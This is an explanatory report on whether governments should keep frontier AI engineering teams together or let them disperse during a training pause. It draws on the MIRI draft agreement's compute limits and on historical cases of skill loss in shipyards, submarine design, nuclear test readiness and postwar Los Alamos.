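# Keeping Frontier AI Teams Together or Letting Them Disperse During a Training Pause

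## What happens to AI engineers when frontier training is halted

A training pause is an agreed halt to the training of AI models above a set scale or capability. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. Some researchers, legislators and employees of AI companies have been asking for one, or for the means to impose one, mostly because they fear that AI may soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. Proposals for such agreements cover computer chips in much more detail than engineers. A halt would leave the several thousand engineers who know how to build the most capable models without their main work. Governments could pay these engineers to stay together, which would make them easier to monitor and able to restart training quickly. Governments could also let them move to other jobs, which would slow a restart but take their skills to new employers and perhaps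 to new countries.

The only AI pauses available to study are a few that companies imposed on themselves in 2026, each lasting some weeks. Arguments about what happens to the engineers therefore rely on draft agreements and on other fields where governments stopped or cut back specialists' work, such as nuclear testing and submarine design.

### What a pause would forbid

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Training software adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, step by step until the model does well at predicting text or solving tasks. Pre-training on an enormous body of data gives the model general abilities, and post-training then shapes it for use. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest capability reached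 so far and uses thousands of specialised chips at once.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, has published a full draft of a pause agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition, open to other states, that would halt the most advanced training for as long as the danger lasts, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

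| Size of training run | Rule under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports code, data and expected size in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing; developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including further training of models older than the agreement | Banned |

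The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the present frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that much, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A well-funded university laboratory could therefore keep training small models without asking permission. Larger clusters would have to be in facilities open to inspectors.

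Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, would stay lawful. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow. The MIRI draft would also allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and robots for specific tasks. The coalition's technical body could authorise training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations.

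For engineers, the limit on run size probably matters less than the ban on research. The draft restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a run over scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but think it necessary, because the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a developer who stayed within the size limit could build a model that would take 27 times as much computation today. States would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, so a specialist in training methods could not continue that work at a university.

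### Who the engineers are

Building a frontier model takes several kinds of specialists. Some design its architecture and the algorithms that adjust its parameters, while others select or generate the training data. Others divide the computation among thousands of chips and keep it running, or handle post-training. A frontier team has all of these skills and can train a model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

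Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based largely on counting names in papers and announcements. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement lists 470 contributors, Google's Gemini 1.5 report lists 1,135, and Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 559. The Chinese lists are shorter, with 199 names for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. Together these make 2,708. Anthropic and xAI publish too little to count, and other companies may have capable teams, so Scher and colleagues raised the total to 5,000.

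This estimate could be too high or too low. A contributor list can include people who did evaluation or product work and could not restart training by themselves, and it misses everyone the companies have hired since. The split by country is even less reliable. Names on the three Chinese lists make up a fifth of the total, but that share may depend as much on who gets credit on a paper as on the size of the teams. Even if the true figure were 2,500 or 10,000, a government would face much the same problem, because it could list these people by name but could not know them all personally.

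Only a fraction of the 5,000 may be critical. Scher and colleagues think the number is likely in the hundreds, but the evidence they cite is thin. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, guessed that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. That is one manager's view of whom he would put in charge, and those people would still need colleagues. Beyond the companies, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Many of them could presumably learn to do frontier work, but few have done it.

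### Know-how, restart time and breakout time

Know-how is what a team can do because its members have practised and worked together, including what they have never written down. A lab can store code, papers and the parameters of finished models for the length of a pause, but an engineer's ability to judge, three weeks into a training run, whether an odd reading is noise or a reason to stop exists only in the engineer. Some of that ability may also depend on close colleagues.

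Restart time is the time from the decision to resume until a team is again training at the level where it stopped. It depends on both hardware and people. Under the MIRI draft, most chips would stay in place and keep running old models, so nobody would have to rebuild the data centres. But inspectors might require slow connections between the chips, since training needs far more bandwidth than inference, and a state would then have to rewire the chips to resume.

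Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from what an agreement permits to a dangerous capability. Arms controllers used the idea in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited its centrifuges and enriched uranium stock so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, giving other states time to notice and respond. A proposal that circulated shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 would apply the same method to AI. Negotiators would set the permitted level low enough to keep any violator two to three years away from AI that can improve itself without human help, or that can help someone carry out a biological attack.

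The target breakout time for AI is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. Each additional pound of enriched uranium takes roughly the same work as the one before, but each better AI model speeds up the work on its successor, so the estimates have wide error bars. If negotiators estimate a breakout time of three years and it turns out to be one, there is still time to act, but there may not be if they estimate one year and it turns out to be four months.

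This calculation assumes that a team is already in place. The September proposal assumes that a violator has skilled people and ample resources. The Iran deal similarly restricted mainly equipment and material, and left the country's scientists in place. The proposal also estimated that fully self-improving AI was only one to two years beyond that month's frontier. If so, a pause at that frontier would miss the target from the first day. The suggested remedies were to destroy the parameters of the newest models and to reduce the number of chips any company may hold. A slower restart would also buy time, but it would depend on people rather than on parameters or chips.

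Dispersing a team delays a violator only if people are the bottleneck. A violator who needs a year to gather chips can hire engineers during the same year, so dispersal adds little delay. Scher and colleagues think that destroying existing chips and the chip supply chain might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they chose to keep both under monitoring. Under a plan like theirs, the chips would already be installed, so how quickly a team could reassemble matters a good deal.

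### Three courses for a frontier team

Suppose first that a government pays a frontier team to stay together and do nothing the agreement restricts. At first the team could resume frontier training very quickly, though its skills may fade with disuse. Inspectors have a staff list and a few buildings to watch, and no new company or country acquires the team's skills as long as the pay keeps people in place. But idle researchers can still develop ideas. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on some alternative approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Monitoring data centres would not detect such a project.

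The same team could instead take on work that the agreement allows, such as narrow medical or scientific models, safety evaluations, and approved runs below 10²⁴ FLOP. Its members would keep practising many of the same skills on smaller machines, so this option probably allows the fastest restart, and they would be less likely to leave than if they had no work. Inspectors would still know where everyone is, but they would have to distinguish permitted from restricted research when the same people could do either with similar tools. A sudden rise in power use would also be less suspicious than at an idle laboratory.

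If a team disperses to banks, hospitals, start-ups and universities, a company that wants to resume training has to find the former members, persuade them to return and get them working together again, and some will have forgotten things or lost interest. Inspectors have to follow individuals instead of visiting one site. Article IX of the MIRI draft lists monitoring former researchers' employment among its possible checks. Dispersal also increases the number of organisations and countries with at least one experienced person on staff. Whether this leads to more frontier teams depends on how much of the know-how one engineer takes with them.

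Negotiators would have to decide for both sides at once whether teams stay together. Each government would like to keep its own team intact and see its rival's disperse, because an intact team could resume training sooner if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts China six to seven months behind. If American and Chinese teams resumed on the same day and the American one needed half a year longer to get back to speed, the American lead would be more or less gone.

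ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They follow it by training on the outputs of American models, reading blog posts and picking up ideas from San Francisco house parties, among other ways. Nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from conversation and job changes, so governments cannot use the estimate to work out how much a scattered team would give away. Still, it gives Washington more reason than Beijing to worry about such leaks.

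Under the MIRI draft, a state must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, and in that time the coalition may act to ensure that the state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Inspectors can seal or remove chips, but it is much less clear what they could do about an intact team that is free to go back to work.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement on a pause would matter most, are discussing narrower AI safety measures. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Before leaving for China, Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open a direct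 channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said in the same week that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

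*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask for a pause.

In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. His proposals included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A wait that short would hardly disturb a frontier team, whose members would stay on the payroll and work on other things.

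A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require companies developing advanced AI to suspend that work until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Because the bill would apply only in the United States, American engineers could be left without frontier work while companies abroad were still training and hiring. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported the bill's introduction in September, and Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders pressed for a pause again on the Senate floor on 2 December. He intends to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January.

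## How much skill an idle team keeps and how fast it can restart

A training pause could end by agreement, or one party could withdraw or cheat, and the others would then want to know how soon a frontier team could be training again. Keeping the team together shortens that time, though by less than one might expect, because several things a training run needs do not depend on the staff. A team that does no training for years will also presumably lose skill. Nobody has measured how much an AI team would lose, but economists have studied skill loss in shipyards and aircraft factories, and the British and American governments have had to plan for it with submarine designers and nuclear test scientists.

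### The parts of a restart

To resume training, a company needs its people, its code and tools, its data, and a working cluster, meaning thousands of chips connected fast enough to train one model together. Then it has to do the training run itself.

Keeping a team together speeds a restart mostly by making staff available sooner. Members of an intact team can come to work the next day, while those of a dispersed team may still be giving notice to new employers or moving house.

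Code survives well in storage, but training code relies on chip drivers and mathematical libraries that outside suppliers keep changing, so after two years it may no longer run on updated machines. The engineers who wrote it could probably repair it in days or weeks, but engineers new to the code would take longer. A company could avoid most of this trouble by saving a copy of its whole software setup.

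Training data last even better, because a cleaned and filtered collection of text does not deteriorate. A model trained on it would only lack information about the years of the pause. A pause would disrupt post-training more, because companies pay large numbers of contractors to write and rate answers and would have to hire them again. Keeping a frontier team together does little to speed up that hiring.

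Getting the computing cluster running again may take longest. Even if the chips had stayed in place, a company might have to restore the fast connections between them and then test thousands of links. xAI said in 2024 that it had built a data centre with 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. Rewiring an existing building should take less time, but restarting could take much longer if inspectors had removed the chips. Frontier engineers can find faulty machines but can do little about the supply of cable or electricity.

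A training run takes weeks or months on a given number of chips, however good the team is. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of pre-training on about 16,000 chips. Restart time ends once such a run is under way, so the time until a new model is ready also includes the length of the run. A company that stopped partway through a run could shorten this by continuing from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training.

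Most of the preparation can go on at the same time. Roughly, then:

restart time = the longest of (people, code, data, cluster) + trial runs

During the weeks of trial runs, a team finds out what no longer works. Suppose the cluster takes four months to prepare. An intact team that needs one month of trials is training again after five months, while a dispersed team that needs six months to reassemble and three months of trials takes nine. If the cluster instead takes a year, the dispersed team can reassemble in the meantime. The intact team then needs 13 months and the dispersed one 15, so the gap shrinks from four months to two. These figures are only illustrative, but slower hardware generally narrows the gap until only the difference in trial runs remains, which depends on how much people have forgotten.

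### What fades and what a company can store

Meta's account of training a large language model gives some idea of how much of an engineer's judgement a company can turn into records and software. *OPT* (2022), by Susan Zhang and colleagues, describes a run of about two months on 992 chips. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. At times the model's error rose suddenly, and the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and made the training steps smaller. Meta also published the team's logbook, so a newcomer can read what they tried. Reading it helps somewhat, but doesn't give the newcomer practice making those decisions at night while an expensive cluster stands idle.

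Two years later, Meta's Llama 3 team had about 16 times as many chips and 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. So within two years Meta had moved much of the skill of handling interruptions from people into code, which a company can store. Later AI systems may take over more of it. An idle team's forgetting therefore matters less than it would have in 2022, though the faults left for people to solve are presumably unusual ones, for which old logs are least useful.

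Smaller permitted runs would preserve some of this skill. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about 12 days. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, such a cluster would break down about once every two days, compared with eight times a day for Meta's. The engineers would practise routine work but would rarely encounter the problems that appear only when many thousands of chips work together.

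A pause does not affect every cause of forgetting equally. *Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) lists people leaving, records going missing, technologies becoming obsolete and social networks decaying. In normal times, obsolescence is probably the worst of these for an AI engineer, because someone who takes a year off has to catch up with changes in how competitors train models. If the whole frontier stops, the best method available on the day of the halt is still the best when training resumes, so an idle engineer only has to remember it.

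That argument depends on everyone stopping. If American companies paused while Chinese ones continued, the American engineers' methods would go out of date at the usual speed, however much Washington paid to keep them together. Secret research would have the same effect, and so would lawful work on smaller models if it produced better methods. The MIRI draft bans research partly to prevent this. Chips and software for running existing models would also keep changing, so a returning team would have to relearn some things even if nobody had trained a better model.

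### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships during the Second World War. Because these cargo vessels had a nearly standard design and the yards opened at different times, economists can compare how each yard improved. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a Substack essay on César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025), reports that in 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the yards' rising output per worker to learning. Like most researchers on learning at the time, Rapping assumed that a yard's experience only accumulates.

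Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). They let a yard's stock of experience shrink a little each month:

K(t) = λ × K(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of experience in month t, q(t) is that month's output, and λ is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the yard forgets nothing. The economists estimated λ from monthly records of output and labour, and concluded that the yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their experience every month. At 25 percent, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep about 3 percent of its experience.

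Peter Thompson doubted this. His objection starts from an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997), which used historical records of Calship, one of the largest yards, to show that output per worker rose along with the amount of equipment. Quality also fell, since ships built faster were more likely to develop fractures serious enough to threaten their crews. A yard with more cranes and lower standards builds faster even if its workers have learned nothing, so a model that leaves out equipment and quality will overstate how much they learned from experience.

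Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, then re-estimated forgetting using records in the US National Archives that let him control for changes in the mix of ships. If a yard switches some of its workers to another type of vessel, its productivity may drop for a while, which can look like forgetting. Thompson found much lower rates than earlier estimates and thought that the true rate "may well be zero". According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 percent a month and infers that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6 percent, but at 3 percent the yard would lose only about a third.

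Evidence from aircraft led to a similar dispute. *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), by C. Lanier Benkard, examined the labour needed to build each Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed's output collapsed in the mid-1970s and recovered a few years later. Labour per aircraft rose when output fell, which a simple learning curve cannot explain, because the total number of aircraft built was still growing. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4 percent of its experience a month, leaving roughly 61 percent after a year.

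Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, summarises another explanation, from the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas and knew its production line. The three compared costs before and after strikes at McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed. During the strikes, assembly workers were away and could forget, but supervisors and managers worked on the line in their place. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. The economists then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages, and finished aircraft grounded for maintenance, whose owners might demand parts from aircraft still on the line. The model matched the MD-80's costs closely without assuming any forgetting. Their case is weaker for the L-1011, because they had to use a substitute for Lockheed's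 unavailable data on parts shortages.

The table shows how each rate would affect a factory that stopped completely. The last column is based on a common rule of thumb that each doubling of experience cuts labour per unit by 20 percent. Losing half the experience undoes one doubling, which raises labour per unit by a quarter.

| Source of the rate | Loss per month | Experience left after one year | Experience left after three years | Extra labour per unit after one year |
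|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% | Under 1% | About 90–200% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | About 4% | 61% | 23% | 17% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, as Hidalgo reports him | 3–6% | 48–69% | 11–33% | 13–27% |

Most of the disagreement is about what else was happening in the factories. Recessions, strikes and product changes tend to coincide with falls in output, so an economist who leaves them out will attribute their effects to forgetting. Estimates of forgetting have been smaller when the data on equipment, parts and product mix were better, which is a reason to trust the lower figures. Even at Benkard's rate, a team that had been idle for three years would need about 60 percent more labour for the same job, which would slow it down but hardly return it to a beginner's level.

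*On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) used records of ambulance companies and their crews to show that staff turnover did about twice as much damage as the decay of individual skill. If frontier teams are similar, an idle but intact team avoids the larger loss. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (Agrawal and Muthulingam, 2015) covers 2,732 quality initiatives at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. The suppliers lost more than a tenth of their quality gains each year, a much slower loss than in the early shipyard estimates. Gains built into technology faded less than those that depended on routines or operators, which fits Meta's experience with automatic restarts.

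Model training only partly resembles shipbuilding. A shipyard builds the same product repeatedly, so economists can measure how many hours each copy takes. A frontier team carries out a few large runs a year and changes its method every time, so there is no obvious unit whose labor hours could be tracked through a pause. The team also keeps far more of its method in software than a riveter or welder could. But a yard that has lost some skill still produces ships, only more slowly, while a training run that goes wrong in its third week may produce nothing useful. The shipyard rates are therefore a reason to doubt that a team forgets nearly everything in a year, but they can't be used to estimate how many months a three-year pause would add to a restart. Work on complex designs, with long gaps between projects, is a closer match.

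### Keeping submarine designers between projects

A nuclear submarine takes well over a decade to design and build, and a country may start a new class only once in a generation, so designers who finish one class may have no other to work on. RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, studied this problem for the British and American governments.

Britain had already let a gap open between submarine programmes in the 1990s, when work on its Vanguard-class missile submarines ran down before the next class, Astute, was well under way. Employment at the Barrow shipyard fell from about 13,000 to about 3,000, and many experienced designers and engineers retired or found other jobs. When the yard began work on Astute, it had fewer people with experience designing submarines, and it was also adopting unfamiliar computer-aided design tools. By 2009 the programme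 was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over budget. The Ministry of Defence and the builder, BAE Systems, turned to the American submarine builder Electric Boat. Its engineers helped rescue the design, and one of its managers took charge of the project at Barrow.

The loss of designers doesn't explain all of the delay. The ministry had also handed much more responsibility to its contractor and cut its own technical staff, and the new software would have caused trouble even for a full workforce. But RAND's British study, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005), treated the gap between classes as a danger in itself and examined how the country could sustain its designers and builders through the next gap.

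John Schank and colleagues at RAND studied the American case in *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007). The design of the Virginia class was nearly finished, and for the first time since the 1950s the United States had no new nuclear submarine to design. The Navy could let the workforce shrink and rebuild it for the next class, pay for more designers than it needed in the meantime, or start the next class early and spread its design over more years. Schank and colleagues took into account that people leave, that a yard can absorb only so many recruits at once, and that recruits are less productive for years. They recommended an early, slower start or a surplus of designers, because either would give the next class a better chance of arriving on time and on budget.

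A small core is so valuable because each experienced person can train only a limited number of recruits. Suppose that a design office needs 900 people, that each experienced person can train two newcomers a year, and that newcomers can then train others. A core of 300 reaches 900 in one year. A core of 100 needs two years, and an office that has lost everybody has to work out how to do the job again before it can teach it. These numbers are illustrative, but the same logic applies to a frontier team. If, as Scher and colleagues think, only a few hundred of the 5,000 technical staff are critical, a government could preserve much of its ability to restart by keeping them, and a rival who wanted to slow the restart would need them to leave.

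Britain could borrow designers because its ally was still building submarines. During a general pause, no other country would be training frontier models, so a government that had let its own team disperse could get help only from an ally that had kept its team together.

Keeping a core of designers does not protect the rest of a programme. The US Navy began the successor to its Ohio-class missile submarines early and kept its designers busy, but after a review in 2024 it expected the first boat to be 12 to 16 months late, largely because suppliers were late with major parts. A frontier team would also depend on chip makers, network suppliers and data centre builders, who might have lost staff of their own.

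### Keeping nuclear test scientists ready

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have tried for longer than anyone else to keep specialists ready to resume work that their government has stopped. The United States carried out the last of its 1,054 nuclear tests on 23 September 1992, underground in Nevada. The following month President George H. W. Bush signed a law imposing a nine-month moratorium, which President Bill Clinton extended. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force, so the halt in testing depends mainly on the decisions of successive presidents.

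The laboratories and the armed forces worried that they would lose both confidence in the weapons and the people who understood them. When Clinton came out in favour of a complete ban on nuclear tests in August 1995, he attached six safeguards. The United States would run a programme to keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing, maintain modern laboratories with work interesting enough to attract and retain scientists, and keep a basic ability to test again if the treaty no longer bound it. The other three safeguards dealt with monitoring, intelligence on other countries, and the president's readiness to withdraw if officials could no longer vouch for a critical type of warhead. The Kennedy administration had accepted similar conditions in 1963 to win support for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

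The programme that followed, called stockpile stewardship, is close to what an AI team kept together on other work would look like. Scientists take old warheads apart and inspect them. They simulate explosions on some of the world's fastest computers and recreate parts of the process with lasers and X-ray machines. In Nevada they run subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. These experiments give underground crews and instrument specialists some practice at test-like work, much as small permitted training runs might for AI engineers. Each year the laboratory directors report to the government on whether the weapons still work and whether they see a need to test.

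The programme has been expensive. Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs it, more than $19 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2025. Much of that now pays for refurbishing warheads and rebuilding factories, so the total overstates what it costs to keep scientists ready. The government had reason to pay for the scientists mainly because it had weapons to maintain, and a frontier AI team would have no comparable stockpile to look after during a pause.

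Officials have also put numbers on the restart. In the 1990s the government expected to need 24 to 36 months to prepare a test. The administration of George W. Bush wanted to cut this to 18 months, but Congress was willing to pay only for 24. Later NNSA plans gave different times for different kinds of test:

| Purpose of the test | Official time to prepare |
|---|---|
| A simple test, with some rules waived | 6 to 10 months |
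| A fully instrumented test of an existing type of weapon | 24 to 36 months |
| A test to develop a new capability | 60 months |

The simple test would mainly show that the United States was willing to test, and scientists would learn little from it. Similarly, an AI team might repeat its last training run fairly soon but need much longer to improve on it. Negotiators who talk about a single restart time should say whether they mean the time to repeat the last run or the time to improve on it.

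The weapons laboratories once restarted testing much faster. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, a pace it could hardly have kept up without months of preparation. The United States set off an underground explosion on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet test. Both countries had kept their weapons laboratories at full strength, and nearly everyone in them had worked on tests within the past three years. Today's official restart times are much longer, partly because of safety rules that did not exist in 1961 and partly because the holes, equipment and crews are no longer kept ready.

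Nobody has tested whether the official times for resuming nuclear tests are right. The Energy Department's inspector general warned in 2002 that readiness was at risk, in part because experienced staff were leaving. Most of the others have since left because of age, as a physicist who was 25 at the last test would be 59 in 2026. Money and laboratories can keep a succession of scientists in place, but the newer ones have never carried out a test. An AI team would take decades to develop that weakness. After a pause of two or three years, almost every member of an intact team would still have first-hand experience of training frontier models.

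An institution can survive and still lose a particular skill. In 1989, American plants stopped making a secret warhead material code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more of it for refurbished W76 warheads, the agency had few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished warhead came about a year late. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had argued years earlier that much of weapons design also depends on such unwritten knowledge. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a small group that cleans data or maintains one piece of training software, and that nobody thinks to include among the key staff.

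Readiness has also depended on ordinary politics. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 300 NNSA employees, then tried within days to bring most of them back. It had trouble reaching some of them because it lacked their private contact details. During the government shutdown that October, the agency sent about 1,400 employees home without pay. Although these were federal staff and the laboratories' scientists work for contractors, a stipend for AI engineers would be just as vulnerable to a budget dispute.

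On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, so the moratorium already allowed them. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in 2020. The organisation that monitors the test ban said its sensors had found nothing to support the accusation. The dispute makes the ability to resume testing more valuable to Washington, but official estimates of the time needed for a useful test are still measured in years.

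## What is lost and what spreads when a team breaks up

When a frontier team breaks up, its employer loses the joint skill its members built by working together, and nobody else gains it. Each member also leaves with methods, judgement and knowledge of what the team tried without success, all of which are useful elsewhere. The loss of joint skill can be much larger or much smaller than the gain from what members take elsewhere.

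Historians know most about nuclear weapons teams, because governments tried hard to keep them together and to stop people from taking secrets abroad. More recent evidence comes from the AI industry, where groups of researchers have repeatedly left one company to build models at another. None of those moves happened during a halt in training, though, and nearly all were heavily funded.

### What one person can carry

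An engineer who leaves a frontier team cannot lawfully take its code or model parameters. It is harder to police what the engineer knows, such as which kinds of text belong in the training data, which warning signs during a run matter, and which promising ideas failed. Companies publish few of their failures, so outsiders have few ways to learn about them except from people who worked there.

How much a departing team member helps a new employer depends mostly on what that employer already has. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a country that wants to build a nuclear weapon needs, among other things, enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. One experienced bomb designer meets only one of these needs. Similarly, a government with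 no AI industry that hired one frontier engineer would still need chips, a data centre and dozens of other specialists, though the engineer could advise it on whom to hire and what to buy.

The economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). In his model, the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one weak task can ruin the product. Suppose a frontier run involves ten tasks and succeeds only if all ten go right. A group of beginners with a 50 percent chance at each task has about a 0.1 percent chance overall. An expert who raises one task to 95 percent raises the group's chance to about 0.2 percent. A group that already has a 95 percent chance at nine tasks and a 50 percent chance at the tenth succeeds about 32 percent of the time, and the same expert, working on the tenth task, raises that to about 60 percent.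 These figures are invented, and a good engineer would probably help with more than one task, but they show why the same person can help an established group much more than a group of beginners.

Knowledge of failures may be most useful to skilled teams that are short of chips, as several Chinese companies are. Suppose a group is considering 20 changes to its training method, 17 of which don't work, and each test takes 1,000 chips for a week. A company with 100,000 chips can test all 20 in one week, so a new colleague who knows which ones to skip saves it some computation but no time. The same colleague would save 17 weeks for a competent group with only 1,000 chips.

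All of this applies to people who leave one at a time. Colleagues who move together keep some of their joint skill, and can do things at the new employer that the same number of strangers could not.

### Los Alamos after 1945

Los Alamos was the laboratory in New Mexico where the United States, with British help, designed the first atomic bombs. *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, puts its staff at 3,000 at the wartime peak and close to 1,000 by October 1945, about two months after Japan's surrender. Many scientists had come on loan from universities, which now offered large salaries to rebuild their own departments. Some staff thought the laboratory ought to close, and nobody could promise the others that it wouldn't. Living conditions were also poor, and more people left when the water pipes froze for weeks in February 1946.

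General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project for the army, thought that Los Alamos should keep the core of its weapons staff, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. He chose the physicist Norris Bradbury to replace J. Robert Oppenheimer as director. Bradbury's most effective measure was to announce, in May 1946, that from September the laboratory would no longer pay the fares home of people who left. Those who had been putting off deciding whether to stay made up their minds, and staff numbers settled.

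Los Alamos still had its buildings, equipment and files, but it could not do everything it had done a year earlier. Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, an official record written in 1946 and 1947, report that the laboratory had to replace about 1,600 enlisted men as the army discharged them. Its machine shops fell behind, so it sent some orders for metal and plastic parts to firms on the West Coast and kept the difficult ones. It also moved full-scale production of explosives elsewhere. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that the scientists who had assembled the wartime bombs were going back to civilian jobs, and Los Alamos began training army officers in assembly. In early 1947 the American stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. Staff shortages also held back research on the hydrogen bomb.

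Even so, the remaining staff could repeat what the laboratory had already done. In July 1946 the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll to test their effects on ships. Los Alamos ran the technical work, and the tests took about an eighth of its staff's time. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postwar World* describes the bombs as slightly improved versions of the Nagasaki design and says that weapons work "languished" until then. The laboratory did not test substantially new designs until the spring of 1948.

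Departures do not account for all of this. The laboratory also had no clear mission for a year, and problems at the plutonium reactors limited the number of bombs. But the case suggests a team can lose two thirds of its members and still repeat its last success within a year, while new work suffers for longer.

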